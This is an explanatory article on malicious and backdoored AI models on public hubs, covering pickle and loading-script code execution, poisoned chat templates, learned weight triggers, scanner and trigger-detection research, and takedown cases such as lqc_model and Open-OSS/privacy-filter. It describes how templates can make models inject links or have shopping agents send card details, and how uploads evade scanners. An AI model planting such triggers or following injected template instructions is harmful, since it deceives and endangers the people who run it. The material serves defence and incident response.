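# Malicious and Backdoored AI Models on Public Repositories: Reporting, Takedown and Reaching Those Who Already Downloaded Them

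## How models are shared and how one can be malicious

A malicious AI model is one published with a hidden function that works against the people who download it. The function can be ordinary code in the model's files, or a behaviour of the model itself that appears only under conditions its maker chose. People who run AI models on their own machines mostly get them from a hub, a public site that hosts models for download. Hugging Face runs the largest hub, and Kaggle, ModelScope and Ollama run others. Anyone can open an account and upload a model. The hub can remove a model found to be malicious, but this doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

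Each model on a hub has a repository, which consists of a page and the model's files and has a name that combines the account and the model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes repositories as "version-controlled folders", so the site keeps earlier versions of the files as well as the current one. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026.

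### What a download contains

A model consists mostly of its weights, often billions of numbers, which are set during training and determine what the model produces. A short configuration file records the model's structure, such as its number of layers and vocabulary size. Some repositories also include loading scripts, which are small Python programs. Models built for conversation also come with a chat template, which turns a dialogue into the single text that the model reads.

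Loading a model takes one line of code in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the command downloads the configuration and the weights, builds a model of the right shape filled with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers with the downloaded weights. The files stay on the user's disk in a cache, a folder that users rarely look inside, and the library can load them from there again.

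*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes file formats that store only weights from "self-contained" ones, which store everything needed to rebuild the model in a single step. It also distinguishes formats that describe the model as data from formats that store code objects. Self-contained files are convenient, but rebuilding an arbitrary object can require instructions as well as numbers, and those instructions can be harmful.

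### Hidden code

Pickle, Python's general-purpose way of saving an object to a file, is the standard example of a model format that can run code when loaded. For years it was the usual format for weights in PyTorch, the most common library for building models. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Most of them rebuild the saved data, but instructions can also import a function and call it, and ordinary pickle loading does not limit which function.

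Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless demonstration using a small file that holds one line of text and an added instruction to print a message on the screen. Anyone who opens the file sees the message and then receives the text intact. An attacker would replace the added instruction with one that has no visible effect, and the model would still load and work. PyTorch now has a restricted mode that accepts only numbers and simple data types from a pickle and blocks imports, as Digregorio and colleagues describe, but users can switch it off.

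Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to close this vulnerability. According to its format description, a file starts with eight bytes giving the length of a header, followed by the header in JSON (a plain-text way of writing structured data) and then raw numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit in 2023 found no critical flaw leading to code execution.

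GGUF, the usual format for running compressed models on ordinary computers, also stores weights as plain numbers, with the configuration and chat template in the same file. Düzgün points out that programs that read GGUF go only to the positions listed in the header and ignore any bytes after the last weights, whereas the safetensors loader rejects a file unless its declared contents fill it exactly. The extra bytes do nothing until something extracts and runs them, but two of five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026 relied on this weakness.

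The other place to hide code is in a loading script. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model with a new design needs Python code to specify how its weights work together; without that code, every user would have to rebuild the design by hand. Transformers therefore asks users to opt in to running it, with a setting called `trust_remote_code`. A user who opts in allows everything in the script, so a script that defines an unusual layer could also leave an empty file called "hello" on the desktop. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope. The share is small, but it includes DeepSeek-R1, a very widely used model, so refusing to run any such code would prevent some users from using models they want.

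Whichever route it takes, hidden code runs with the privileges of the program that loads the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) assumes this in its description of the threat. On a typical developer's machine, the code can therefore access the developer's files, saved passwords and access keys.

A safe weight format does not make a model safe, because the weights are only one of its files. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading mechanisms that their makers had presented as secure, and each flaw let a model run code. Two flaws in the Transformers library became public in 2026. In versions before 5.3.0, a crafted configuration file could make the library fetch and run code from another repository, according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-4372*. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records that in version 5.2.0, a value in the configuration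 file could override the user's refusal to run custom code for one type of model. To work out whether a suspect model ran anything on their machine, a user therefore needs to know the library version as well as the weight format.

### A poisoned chat template

Language models work by continuing text. Even a model trained for conversation receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and extends it, which Hugging Face's *Chat templates* calls the critical insight for understanding chat models. A chat template turns a dialogue into that sequence. In an example from Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, a user greets the model and then asks for a new pair of shoes. The template joins the messages into one text, puts markers around each speaker's turn, and adds a final marker where the model's reply should begin.

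Most templates are small programs written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and they run at every exchange. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed what a tampered template can do. As a harmless example, suppose the template checks whether the user's message contains the word "shoes" and, if it does, inserts a line telling the model to recommend red ones. The chat window never displays that line. The user gets recommendations for red shoes when a message mentions shoes, and normal answers on any other subject.

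Fogel and colleagues tested templates of this kind on 18 models. When the chosen phrase appeared, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, they found no measurable loss. The original developer's weights were unchanged, so comparing weights would have shown no difference.

A poisoned template usually cannot access the computer directly. Düzgün notes that the common C++ programs for running GGUF models process templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. The template does harm through what the model writes. The restriction offers less protection now that many models work as agents with permission to run commands or send messages, because a bad output can lead to a harmful action. Fogel and colleagues used poisoned templates to redirect agents in this way.

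Tampering with GGUF files is easy to overlook because the template often comes from someone other than the model's developer. Developers generally publish full-size weights, which volunteers then compress and repackage for home computers. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. These files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which suggests that comparing a suspect template with the developer's own is manageable.

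### A learned trigger

A learned trigger, also called a weight backdoor, is a particular input that somebody has trained a model to respond to with a particular behaviour. The association is spread through the model's weights and involves no program or inserted text. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, built a harmless version by fine-tuning (further training) several models on 2,000 examples, 200 of which contained the meaningless string "tq" and a polite refusal as the answer. One set of models was based on Google's Gemma and trained with "tq" at the end of the request. These models refused 99.7% of requests that ended in "tq" and 0.1% of the same requests without it, so a person trying them on ordinary questions would have had no reason to be suspicious.

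The trigger that an investigator finds and reports may be only one of many inputs that activate the backdoor. In the same experiment, the Gemma models gave the same refusal to about 13% of requests that ended in some other meaningless pair of letters, and the corresponding models based on Alibaba's Qwen did so for 99%.

Learned triggers can also outlive the model that first carried them. People constantly make derived models by fine-tuning an existing one, merging several, or compressing one to save memory, and the new model starts from the old weights. The most popular light form of fine-tuning, LoRA, leaves the original weights *W* as they are and adds a small trained correction, giving *W* + *s*Δ*W*, where *s* sets the strength of the correction. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, prove for a simplified classifier that the correction is sure to override the trigger once

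*s* > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ).

Here σ_pre measures the greatest strength of the original weights, and σ_Δ that of the correction. The term ρ_bd measures how firmly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's answer, and ρ_eff measures how far the correction favours the right answer, minus the correction's own sensitivity to the trigger. In the language models that Luong and Chen measured, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre, so the threshold was high and ordinary LoRA training seldom reached it. Full fine-tuning changes every weight and makes the model forget more, but they call it only a partial remedy. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that a learned trigger still worked about 40% of the time after further training on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's.

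Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", is less predictable. Sumit and colleagues trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger "tq". When the trigger had appeared at random places in the request, Gemma students refused 79% of triggered requests. Qwen students refused 16%, no more than they did with other odd strings, so the backdoor had in effect not transferred. When the trigger came at the end of the request, the teacher added little, because Llama and Gemma students learned the trigger almost as well from the 150 poisoned examples alone. Earlier work cited in the paper found that simple rare triggers do not transfer when the student's training prompts never contain them. A model distilled from a backdoored teacher may or may not have the backdoor, so it needs testing.

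### What a takedown reaches

The response needed depends on the type of attack. Hidden code attacks the computer and may finish within seconds of the model being loaded, so deleting the model afterwards does not undo the theft of a password. A learned trigger corrupts the model's outputs without attacking the computer. Deleting the model ends the exposure on that machine, but any outputs people have already relied on need to be checked, as does every model derived from it. If the template is poisoned, the owner can restore the original and keep the weights, but this does not undo anything an agent has already done in response to the inserted instructions.

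The response begins when somebody confirms that a model is malicious and reports it to the hub. The hub then carries out a takedown, meaning any action that stops people from downloading the repository, whether it disables the page or deletes it. The next steps are to trace the copies, warn the people who hold them, and clean up the affected machines and models. In practice the steps overlap, and when the model contains hidden code, there is a strong case for warning people before the tracing is complete.

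By the time a model is taken down, copies of its files may exist in many other places. The files go from the uploader to the hub, and then into the cache of each prior downloader, the person or system that fetched them while they were available. Companies keep copies on internal servers, and other hubs host mirrors, sometimes in bulk. Siddiq and colleagues link a surge of new repositories on OpenCSG, a smaller hub, in mid-2024 to a feature that imported thousands of repositories from elsewhere. The weights also spread through derived models. Hugging Face's own figures for 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, count 151,448 models on the hub that derive from Qwen, with roughly 180 to 210 new repositories a day. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives more than 300,000 for the Qwen ecosystem as a whole. Nothing suggests that Qwen is malicious,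 but a fault in a base model this popular could spread to a great many others. The weights also end up in finished products, whose users may not know which model is inside.

A takedown prevents new downloads from the hub's server. Unlike a car maker's recall, it does not involve finding existing owners and getting the defect fixed. It does not remove files from users' disks or, by itself, alert users that the files are dangerous. Siddiq and colleagues note that code in a local cache can run again at later loads without network access, so a machine that downloaded a malicious model the day before its takedown can still run the hidden code months later.

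## Confirming that a reported model is malicious

Most models a scanner flags are harmless, so someone has to check a report before the hub removes a model and warns the public. For hidden code, the check must show that loading or running the model makes the computer do something that harms the user. For a learned trigger, it must show that a particular input brings out a harmful behaviour that is otherwise absent, and give some reason to think a person planted it. Hidden code is much easier to confirm, because an investigator can read it or watch it run.

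### Reading a file and running it

A static scanner examines a model file without loading it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on pickle files, lists the functions a file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. This usually takes under a tenth of a second, but a function's name often isn't enough to tell whether its use is harmful. JFrog, a company that sells software security tools, gives the example of `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An image-recognition model, which its uploader had named THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP (FP stands for false positive), used `getattr` to fetch its own "forward" function, the ordinary step that computes an answer. Scanners on Hugging Face marked the file unsafe.

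In 2025 JFrog reviewed all the models that Hugging Face then marked unsafe because of pickle scanning, and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog was promoting a rival scanner, so it had a commercial interest in a high figure, but later academic work found an even higher share of false alarms.

Checking a model against a list of dangerous functions can also miss malicious code. One model that JFrog examined had passed as safe because its file called nothing on the list. When a user loaded it, it fetched a second model that contained the malicious code. An investigator who looks only at the reported repository could clear it by mistake.

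The alternative is runtime analysis, which means loading the model on an isolated machine and recording what happens. Ali and Case built a tool for this called ModelShield. Because some hidden code does nothing until the user runs the model, ModelShield loads the model and then runs it on invented input, such as a random picture for an image model. It records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network address. Loading one model can produce thousands of these calls, mostly from PyTorch. ModelShield therefore labels each call with the model operation that caused it, keeps the label when the model starts new processes, and compares the labelled sequence with 195 attack patterns.

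The patterns need to be fairly strict. A model might read the computer's list of network names and then connect to the internet to download its weights. Both steps are harmless, but a rule that looked only for a file read followed by a connection would flag them as theft. ModelShield's patterns for stolen data also check whether the program sends anything through that connection, and whether the amount sent roughly matches the amount read.

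Ali and Case compared the two approaches on 84 files that other researchers had collected as malicious and 252 harmless ones. The table gives the results for four of the tools they tried.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files found (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Reads the file | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | Reads the file | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Reads the file | 82 | 91 |
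| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |

In 23 of the 37 files that ModelShield missed, the code ran but did nothing harmful, and 16 of those only printed some text. Nine files needed Windows or software that the test machine lacked, and ModelShield caught five of these once the researchers had installed the missing packages. Four were too broken to do anything, and one contained no malicious code. Whether a file that only prints a message is malicious depends partly on the definition, and the table counts such files as correct detections for the static scanners.

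Runtime analysis may miss code that waits for a certain date or input, which someone reading the file might see. Ali and Case recommend using both methods. Processing time is not a strong objection, since ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model and one copy can process about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, checking the roughly 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would take about 674 machine-days, or about a week with a hundred machines. This estimate leaves aside models whose files exceed the tool's 5 GB limit.

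### What a flag is worth

Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 on Hugging Face, 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models scanned there. Hugging Face's own malware scanner had flagged six of the 41 outright and one in part.

On a subset of 10,000 models they ran four static scanners as well, and counted a model as flagged if any of the four objected. This gave 565 flags. They inspected all 565 by hand and confirmed 8 as malicious, so the probability that a flagged model was malicious was

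8 / 565 ≈ 1.4%, or about 1 in 71.

A flagged model in this subset had a 1.4% chance of being malicious, about 18 times the rate of 8 in 10,000 for the subset as a whole. The chance was still low because malicious models are so rare. The scanners wrongly flagged 557 of 9,992 harmless models, or 5.6%, and even a rate of 0.1% would have produced about 10 false alarms alongside the 8 real ones. If a reviewer needed 15 minutes for each flag, checking all 565 would take 141 hours, or nearly 18 hours per malicious model.

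ModelShield found five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading program before their hidden code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. A ModelShield alarm should be much stronger evidence than a static flag, but the 252 harmless files it tested without a false alarm are too few to show how much stronger. A tool that wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless files would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 252, and it would raise about 120 false alarms over 10,000 models. A person still needs to look at what a flagged model did before anyone tells the public about it.

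### The lqc_model case

On 27 March 2026 somebody uploaded a repository called lqc_model to Hugging Face, under an organisation named LQCTestingSpace. Its configuration file described a 24-layer version of Qwen2, one of Alibaba's language models. Weights for such a model would take up about 300 MB, but the weight file was 10.2 KB and contained no weights.

It did contain a pickle instruction to open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to a remote server that lets the server's operator type commands on the victim's computer. The configuration file was there so that the usual one-line loading command would accept the model. If the server had been listening, anyone who ran that command would have given its operator the same access to the machine as they had.

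ModelShield picked up the model on 30 March and recorded the loading command starting a shell, which then tried to connect to an Amazon-hosted server in Singapore. By then the model had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. According to the researchers' advisory, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), every scanner on the model's page had either reported no issue or was still waiting to run. The uploader had packed the file in an old format that PyTorch still opens but the scanners could not read. Academic researchers had already described this weakness, and Ali and Case believe this was its first documented use outside research.

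They reported the model to Hugging Face and the server to Amazon on the day they found it. Hugging Face removed the repository within two days, and Amazon acted on the server. The advisory gives people who downloaded the model before its removal the file name and server address to look for.

The evidence here was very strong. The command was readable in the file, the investigators watched it run, and the mismatch in file size left no innocent explanation for calling it a Qwen2 model. Still, nobody has said publicly who uploaded it or why. The uploader revised the repository 12 times in two days, which the advisory interprets as an attacker improving the code, but the word "Testing" in the name would also fit somebody trying out a technique. Hugging Face didn't need to know the motive, because the 108 downloads put people at risk either way.

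### Attacks and demonstrations

Security researchers upload malicious-looking models to test scanners, which makes counts of "malicious models" hard to interpret. In 2024 JFrog reported about 100 suspect models on Hugging Face and called 10 of them truly malicious. A common demonstration opens the Windows calculator when a user loads the model. This proves that the file can run any command, and a scanner is right to flag it, but the demonstration does not harm the user.

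Another early case was just as ambiguous. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that opened reverse shells, and called the technique "nullifAI". The hub's scanner had missed both because the files were packed in an unusual way and were partly broken, although the code inside still ran. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than an attack in progress, but Hugging Face took them down anyway.

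The 2026 figures show the same mixture on a larger scale. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 malicious models as real-world malware: lqc_model and one that collected details about the machine and sent them to outside servers. Thirty-one of the 41 have names containing "bypass" or "poc", short for proof of concept, so their makers were apparently testing scanners openly. Thirty-five had no recorded downloads. The rarity of real malware probably also explains why ModelScope and Kaggle looked so clean. If it were as common there as on Hugging Face, a scan of 40,000 models would find fewer than one case on average.

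Ignoring the demonstrations would be a mistake, though. The most downloaded of the 41, with 192 downloads, had "scanner-bypass-poc" in its name, and Ali and Case classed its behaviour as code execution and remote control. Automated tools may account for many of those downloads, and somebody who loads models in bulk may never read the name. A hub can sensibly judge the file by what it does to the person who loads it, and consider the uploader's purpose when deciding what to do about the account and how to word the warning.

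The researchers left ModelShield running on Hugging Face until 19 August 2026. It scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 malicious ones, two of which the researchers call real-world malware. It detected one of the two within an hour of upload, but the model had already been downloaded 126 times.

### Why a learned trigger is hard to find

A scanner that looks for hidden code cannot detect a learned trigger, because the model's weights contain no program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the model as having, in effect, learned a conditional instruction. An investigator can see that instruction only by getting the model to act on it.

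PoisonGPT, an early demonstration on a hub, showed how hard a tampered model can be to detect. In 2023 the start-up Mithril Security edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter short of EleutherAI, the model's real developer. Asking about the moon landing produced the false answer, without any secret phrase. The model answered other questions normally and its score on a standard test hardly changed, so a user who tested it on anything else would have found no fault.

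A secret phrase makes the search harder because a tester would have to guess it. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a model corrects a user who suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, but agrees if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

Trying every possible trigger soon becomes impossible as triggers get longer. Language models commonly have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are at least 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible five-token triggers. Testing them all at a million a second would take about a billion years. A search may not need to find the exact trigger, though, because backdoors often respond to similar inputs, as the "tq" backdoor did to other pairs of letters. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest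 model about half the time. Results for larger models varied, and some needed most of the trigger.

### Looking for the trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft avoids guessing by getting the model to reveal its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the poisoned examples seem to stick especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, lets it continue freely, and repeats this with 510 different settings for how it picks the next word. Pieces of the poisoned examples often come out, trigger included. The scanner then collects the strings that keep recurring and gives each candidate *x* a score:

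L(*x*) = average over test prompts of (γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div).

A low score is suspicious. L_attn measures attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate, which tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. L_ent measures how varied the possible outputs are, and is lower when a trigger forces one answer. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer still is with the candidate in the prompt. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. The ten lowest-scoring candidates go to a final test, which checks whether adding one of them changes the model's behavior.

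The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with triggers that produced a fixed sentence, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when triggered. In one of those, it didn't find the real trigger but found another string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which is enough to show that something is wrong with the model.

These are good results for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but they are not yet enough to rely on for a takedown. Thirteen clean models are too few to measure false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. The method was tested only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always gives the same output, and an attacker could train the model further so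 that it ignores inputs that are close to the trigger but don't match it exactly. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

An investigator may also start from a report that names the bad behaviour but not the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation using a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models. The most successful method inserted each of roughly 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The method did well where the backdoor itself worked reliably. But the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates and tried each candidate at the right position in the prompt, so the test measures whether a tester would recognise the trigger after coming across it. Three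 methods that tried to construct the trigger from the model's gradients never recovered it.

The same experiments show how an investigator could wrongly confirm a backdoor. Many strings, known as jailbreaks, can make a model behave badly even though nobody planted them. In one Qwen model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it call harmful requests safe. The planted trigger ranked first but hardly stood out. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a string with a high success rate shows that the behaviour can be elicited, but does not prove that somebody planted a trigger.

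They propose a second measurement to tell the two apart. It uses a quantity σ₁, which captures how strongly the input affects the model's reliance on the weights behind a behaviour such as refusing. For a candidate *c*, the ratio

ρ(*c*) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

was 0.80 or less for nearly all planted triggers and higher for most of the jailbreak strings. A simpler check is to try the candidate on a clean version of the same model, where Hughes and colleagues found no comparable effect. Many models on a hub are fine-tuned from a public base model, so an investigator will often have something close to a clean version to compare.

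Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. In one of the *ToxScreen* attacks, the model turned negative whenever the conversation was about a particular famous person. The attack used no inserted string, so someone who didn't already suspect that person would not find the trigger by searching through strings. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful behaviour and looked for triggers of this kind, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

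Some methods provide a lead but not proof. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector tested on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The detector ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would know roughly where to look next but would not yet have proof to show a hub.

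None of this work documents an attacker planting a learned trigger in a hub model and using it against people who downloaded the model. In these experiments, researchers planted the triggers themselves or used models that other researchers had prepared. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that they don't happen, because the available tools would miss many of them and a victim would have little reason to suspect the model.

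A confirmed trigger need not be malicious either. The makers of Gaperon-8B, a language model, deliberately trained it to switch from English to French when given a specific nine-token Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this trigger to study how backdoors work. A scanner could correctly detect the trigger, but a takedown on that basis would remove a harmless research model.

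### Checking a chat template

A poisoned chat template can cause the same sort of behaviour as a learned trigger, but it is far easier to confirm because the template is text and the condition that triggers the behaviour is written in it. An investigator can format the same conversation with the suspect template and with the developer's own, and see exactly what the suspect one adds.

The damage can be serious enough to justify checking quickly. Fogel and colleagues used a template to insert an instruction telling models to recommend a link the researchers had chosen. The models included the visible link in about 90% of triggered answers and in none without the trigger. The researchers also gave a poisoned model to an online shopping agent. In all four trials that reached the checkout page, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase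 as normal. On a standard set of agent tasks, the inserted instruction succeeded 61%, 69% and 19% of the time with three different models, and at most 0.8% of the time without the trigger.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned files, because they look for malware and a template contains only formatting instructions and text. Comparing every template with the original would catch the attack but also flag many legitimate changes, such as a company adding its own safety instructions. Fogel and colleagues suggest flagging only templates that check the user's message for a specific phrase and then add an instruction for the model. They expect this rule would have flagged both of the poisoned files in their evaluation, although an attacker who anticipated it could disguise the phrase. The rule still seems well worth using to choose which templates a person should read.

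### Acting before the proof is complete

A hub often has to decide while the evidence is still incomplete. Let *p* be the probability that the model is malicious, *D* the harm that a malicious model would do if it stayed up during the investigation, and *W* the harm of blocking a harmless model for the same period. Blocking the model straight away does less expected harm when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

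If the only evidence is a static flag, *p* is about 1.4%, and blocking makes sense only if *D* is at least roughly 70 times *W*. Once an investigator has seen the model connect to an unknown server, *p* might be 90%, and blocking makes sense even if *D* is only a ninth of *W*.

The two harms depend a lot on the model. JFrog found a legitimate model with 3 million monthly downloads that Hugging Face had labelled suspicious. Blocking it for one day could have interrupted about 100,000 downloads, some of them by automated systems that would then have stopped working. It would also have damaged the developer's reputation. For a three-day-old repository from an unknown account, *W* is close to zero, because hardly anyone relies on it. Delay can still be harmful there. lqc_model gained an average of 36 downloads a day, and hidden code can steal a password the first time a model is loaded. So a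 hub could reasonably block new and obscure uploads on fairly weak evidence, and ask for an urgent human check before it blocks a model that many people use.

Quarantine makes early action easier to justify because it lowers *W*. The Python package registry PyPI already quarantines packages. Nobody can install a quarantined package while PyPI staff examine its files, and they can restore it if the report was wrong. Quarantine also preserves the files for investigation. If a hub deletes them at once, other researchers can't check the finding, and people who already downloaded the model may have no file hash to compare with their own copy.

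The strength of a warning can also match the strength of the evidence. A notice that a model is under investigation, with the reason, does limited damage if the suspicion is wrong. Advice to treat a computer as compromised and change every password takes hours to follow, so it should normally wait until somebody has seen what the code does, which may take minutes if the problem is hidden code.

This approach works less well for learned triggers, because the investigation may take weeks and still be inconclusive. An indefinite quarantine would then amount to removal without proof. The hub could set a deadline when it imposes the block, and restore the model after that date unless somebody has produced an input that others can use to reproduce the harmful behaviour.

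## Who is told, and in what order

Anyone who confirms that a model is malicious needs to tell the hub hosting it, because only the hub can stop downloads from its site. Other parties can help with the attacker's server, copies on other hubs and people who already have the files. The order matters because some ways of reporting also alert the attacker.

### Reporting to Hugging Face

Users can report a repository to Hugging Face publicly or privately. To report it publicly, they select the report option from a menu on the repository's page, pick a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and write a description. Malware is not among the listed reasons. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, submitting the report opens a public discussion on the repository. To report it privately, users can email security@huggingface.co, the address that Hugging Face's *Security* gives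 for security questions.

Hugging Face designed the public route for problems other than deliberate attacks. In its 2023 *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, it presented flagging as a way for developers to respond openly to concerns about their models, and asked them to make reasonable efforts to do so. That suits a model that produces insulting text, because its developer may not know about the problem and may want to fix it. But if the developer planted malware, the attacker learns from the report that somebody has found it.

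The attacker can then interfere with the report. According to Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions*, anyone with write access to a repository can lock a discussion and edit or hide other people's comments. Edited comments keep a link to their earlier versions, but hidden comments can never be read again. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, an owner can also turn off discussions or make the repository private, so that visitors get a "not found" error. Making it private stops downloads but also prevents investigators from getting the files, and the owner can make it public again once people have stopped looking. A finder should therefore save the files and record their hashes before posting anything.

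A public report immediately warns anyone who reads the discussion, even if nobody at Hugging Face has looked at it yet. But many people load models with a line of code and never open the page. The accusation may also be wrong, as most scanner flags are. When Hugging Face marked some repositories belonging to CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg, as unsafe, CIRCL said in a forum thread called *Unsafe classification and false-positive* that it was fairly sure this was a mistake and asked where to report it. A reply directed it to the documentation for the pickle scanner, which gives Hugging Face's general website address as the contact. If professional incident responders had to ask, an ordinary user who finds malware may well struggle to find the right address too.

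For malware, it is better to email the hub privately first and open a public discussion only if it doesn't answer. The email should name the account, the repository and its version, give the hash of the malicious file, and say where in the file the problem is. Any public post should leave out the working code. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes a clause in Hugging Face's Content Policy that requires reports to follow the policy too, so a report containing live malware might break the rules.

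### The Open-OSS/privacy-filter case

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS put up a Hugging Face repository with the same name as the model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the account copied OpenAI's description in full. The main difference was an instruction for users to download the repository and run a script.

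HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the script printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader while it fetched a command from JSON Keeper, a public site where anyone can paste text, and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that collected saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker's server. On Macs and Linux machines, the command failed without a visible error.

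The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 recorded downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, thinks both numbers were almost certainly inflated. All but 10 of the accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two patterns: 504 had a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims even when they aren't inflated, and nobody has published an estimate of how many people ran the script.

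HiddenLayer found the malware on the afternoon of 7 May and reported it to Hugging Face's security team. The same day, while the repository was still trending, it published a short advisory to alert people who might already have installed the malware. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms of service and removed it. By 04:14 Pacific time on 8 May, HiddenLayer had updated the advisory to report the removal and add a full analysis, so the removal took less than a day.

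The update also changed the advice. The original advice for anyone who had run the script on Windows was to disconnect the computer from sensitive networks, change their passwords and run a full antivirus scan. The new advice was to wipe the computer instead of trying to clean it, and not to log in to anything from it beforehand. Somebody who read only the first version might have changed their passwords on the infected machine, where the thief could have stolen the new ones. An imperfect early warning may still be worth publishing, but the finder needs to make later corrections easy to notice.

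Some of the accounts that liked the Open-OSS repository also followed an account called anthfu, where HiddenLayer found six more malicious repositories. Their names suggested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models. Their owner had uploaded all six on 24 April, 13 days before HiddenLayer found the Open-OSS repository. Each contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same JSON Keeper page. The updated advisory extended its advice to people who had downloaded these six, but HiddenLayer confirmed the removal of only Open-OSS/privacy-filter.

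HiddenLayer mentions telling Hugging Face but no one else. Somebody may have privately contacted OpenAI, JSON Keeper or the companies hosting the attacker's servers, but no public account records it.

### Who else can help

All seven repositories depended on one JSON Keeper page. HiddenLayer points out that the attacker could use this page to change the malware without touching the repositories. JSON Keeper could have disabled all seven at once by deleting the page, at least until the attacker published new scripts with a new address. Deleting it would also have protected people who had downloaded the files but not yet run them, which a takedown on Hugging Face could not do.

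Other finders have contacted the attacker's hosting company directly, as the researchers who discovered lqc_model did with Amazon. Shutting down a server can destroy the record of which computers connected to it, and that record may be the best list of victims anyone will get. A report to a hosting company should therefore ask it to keep the logs.

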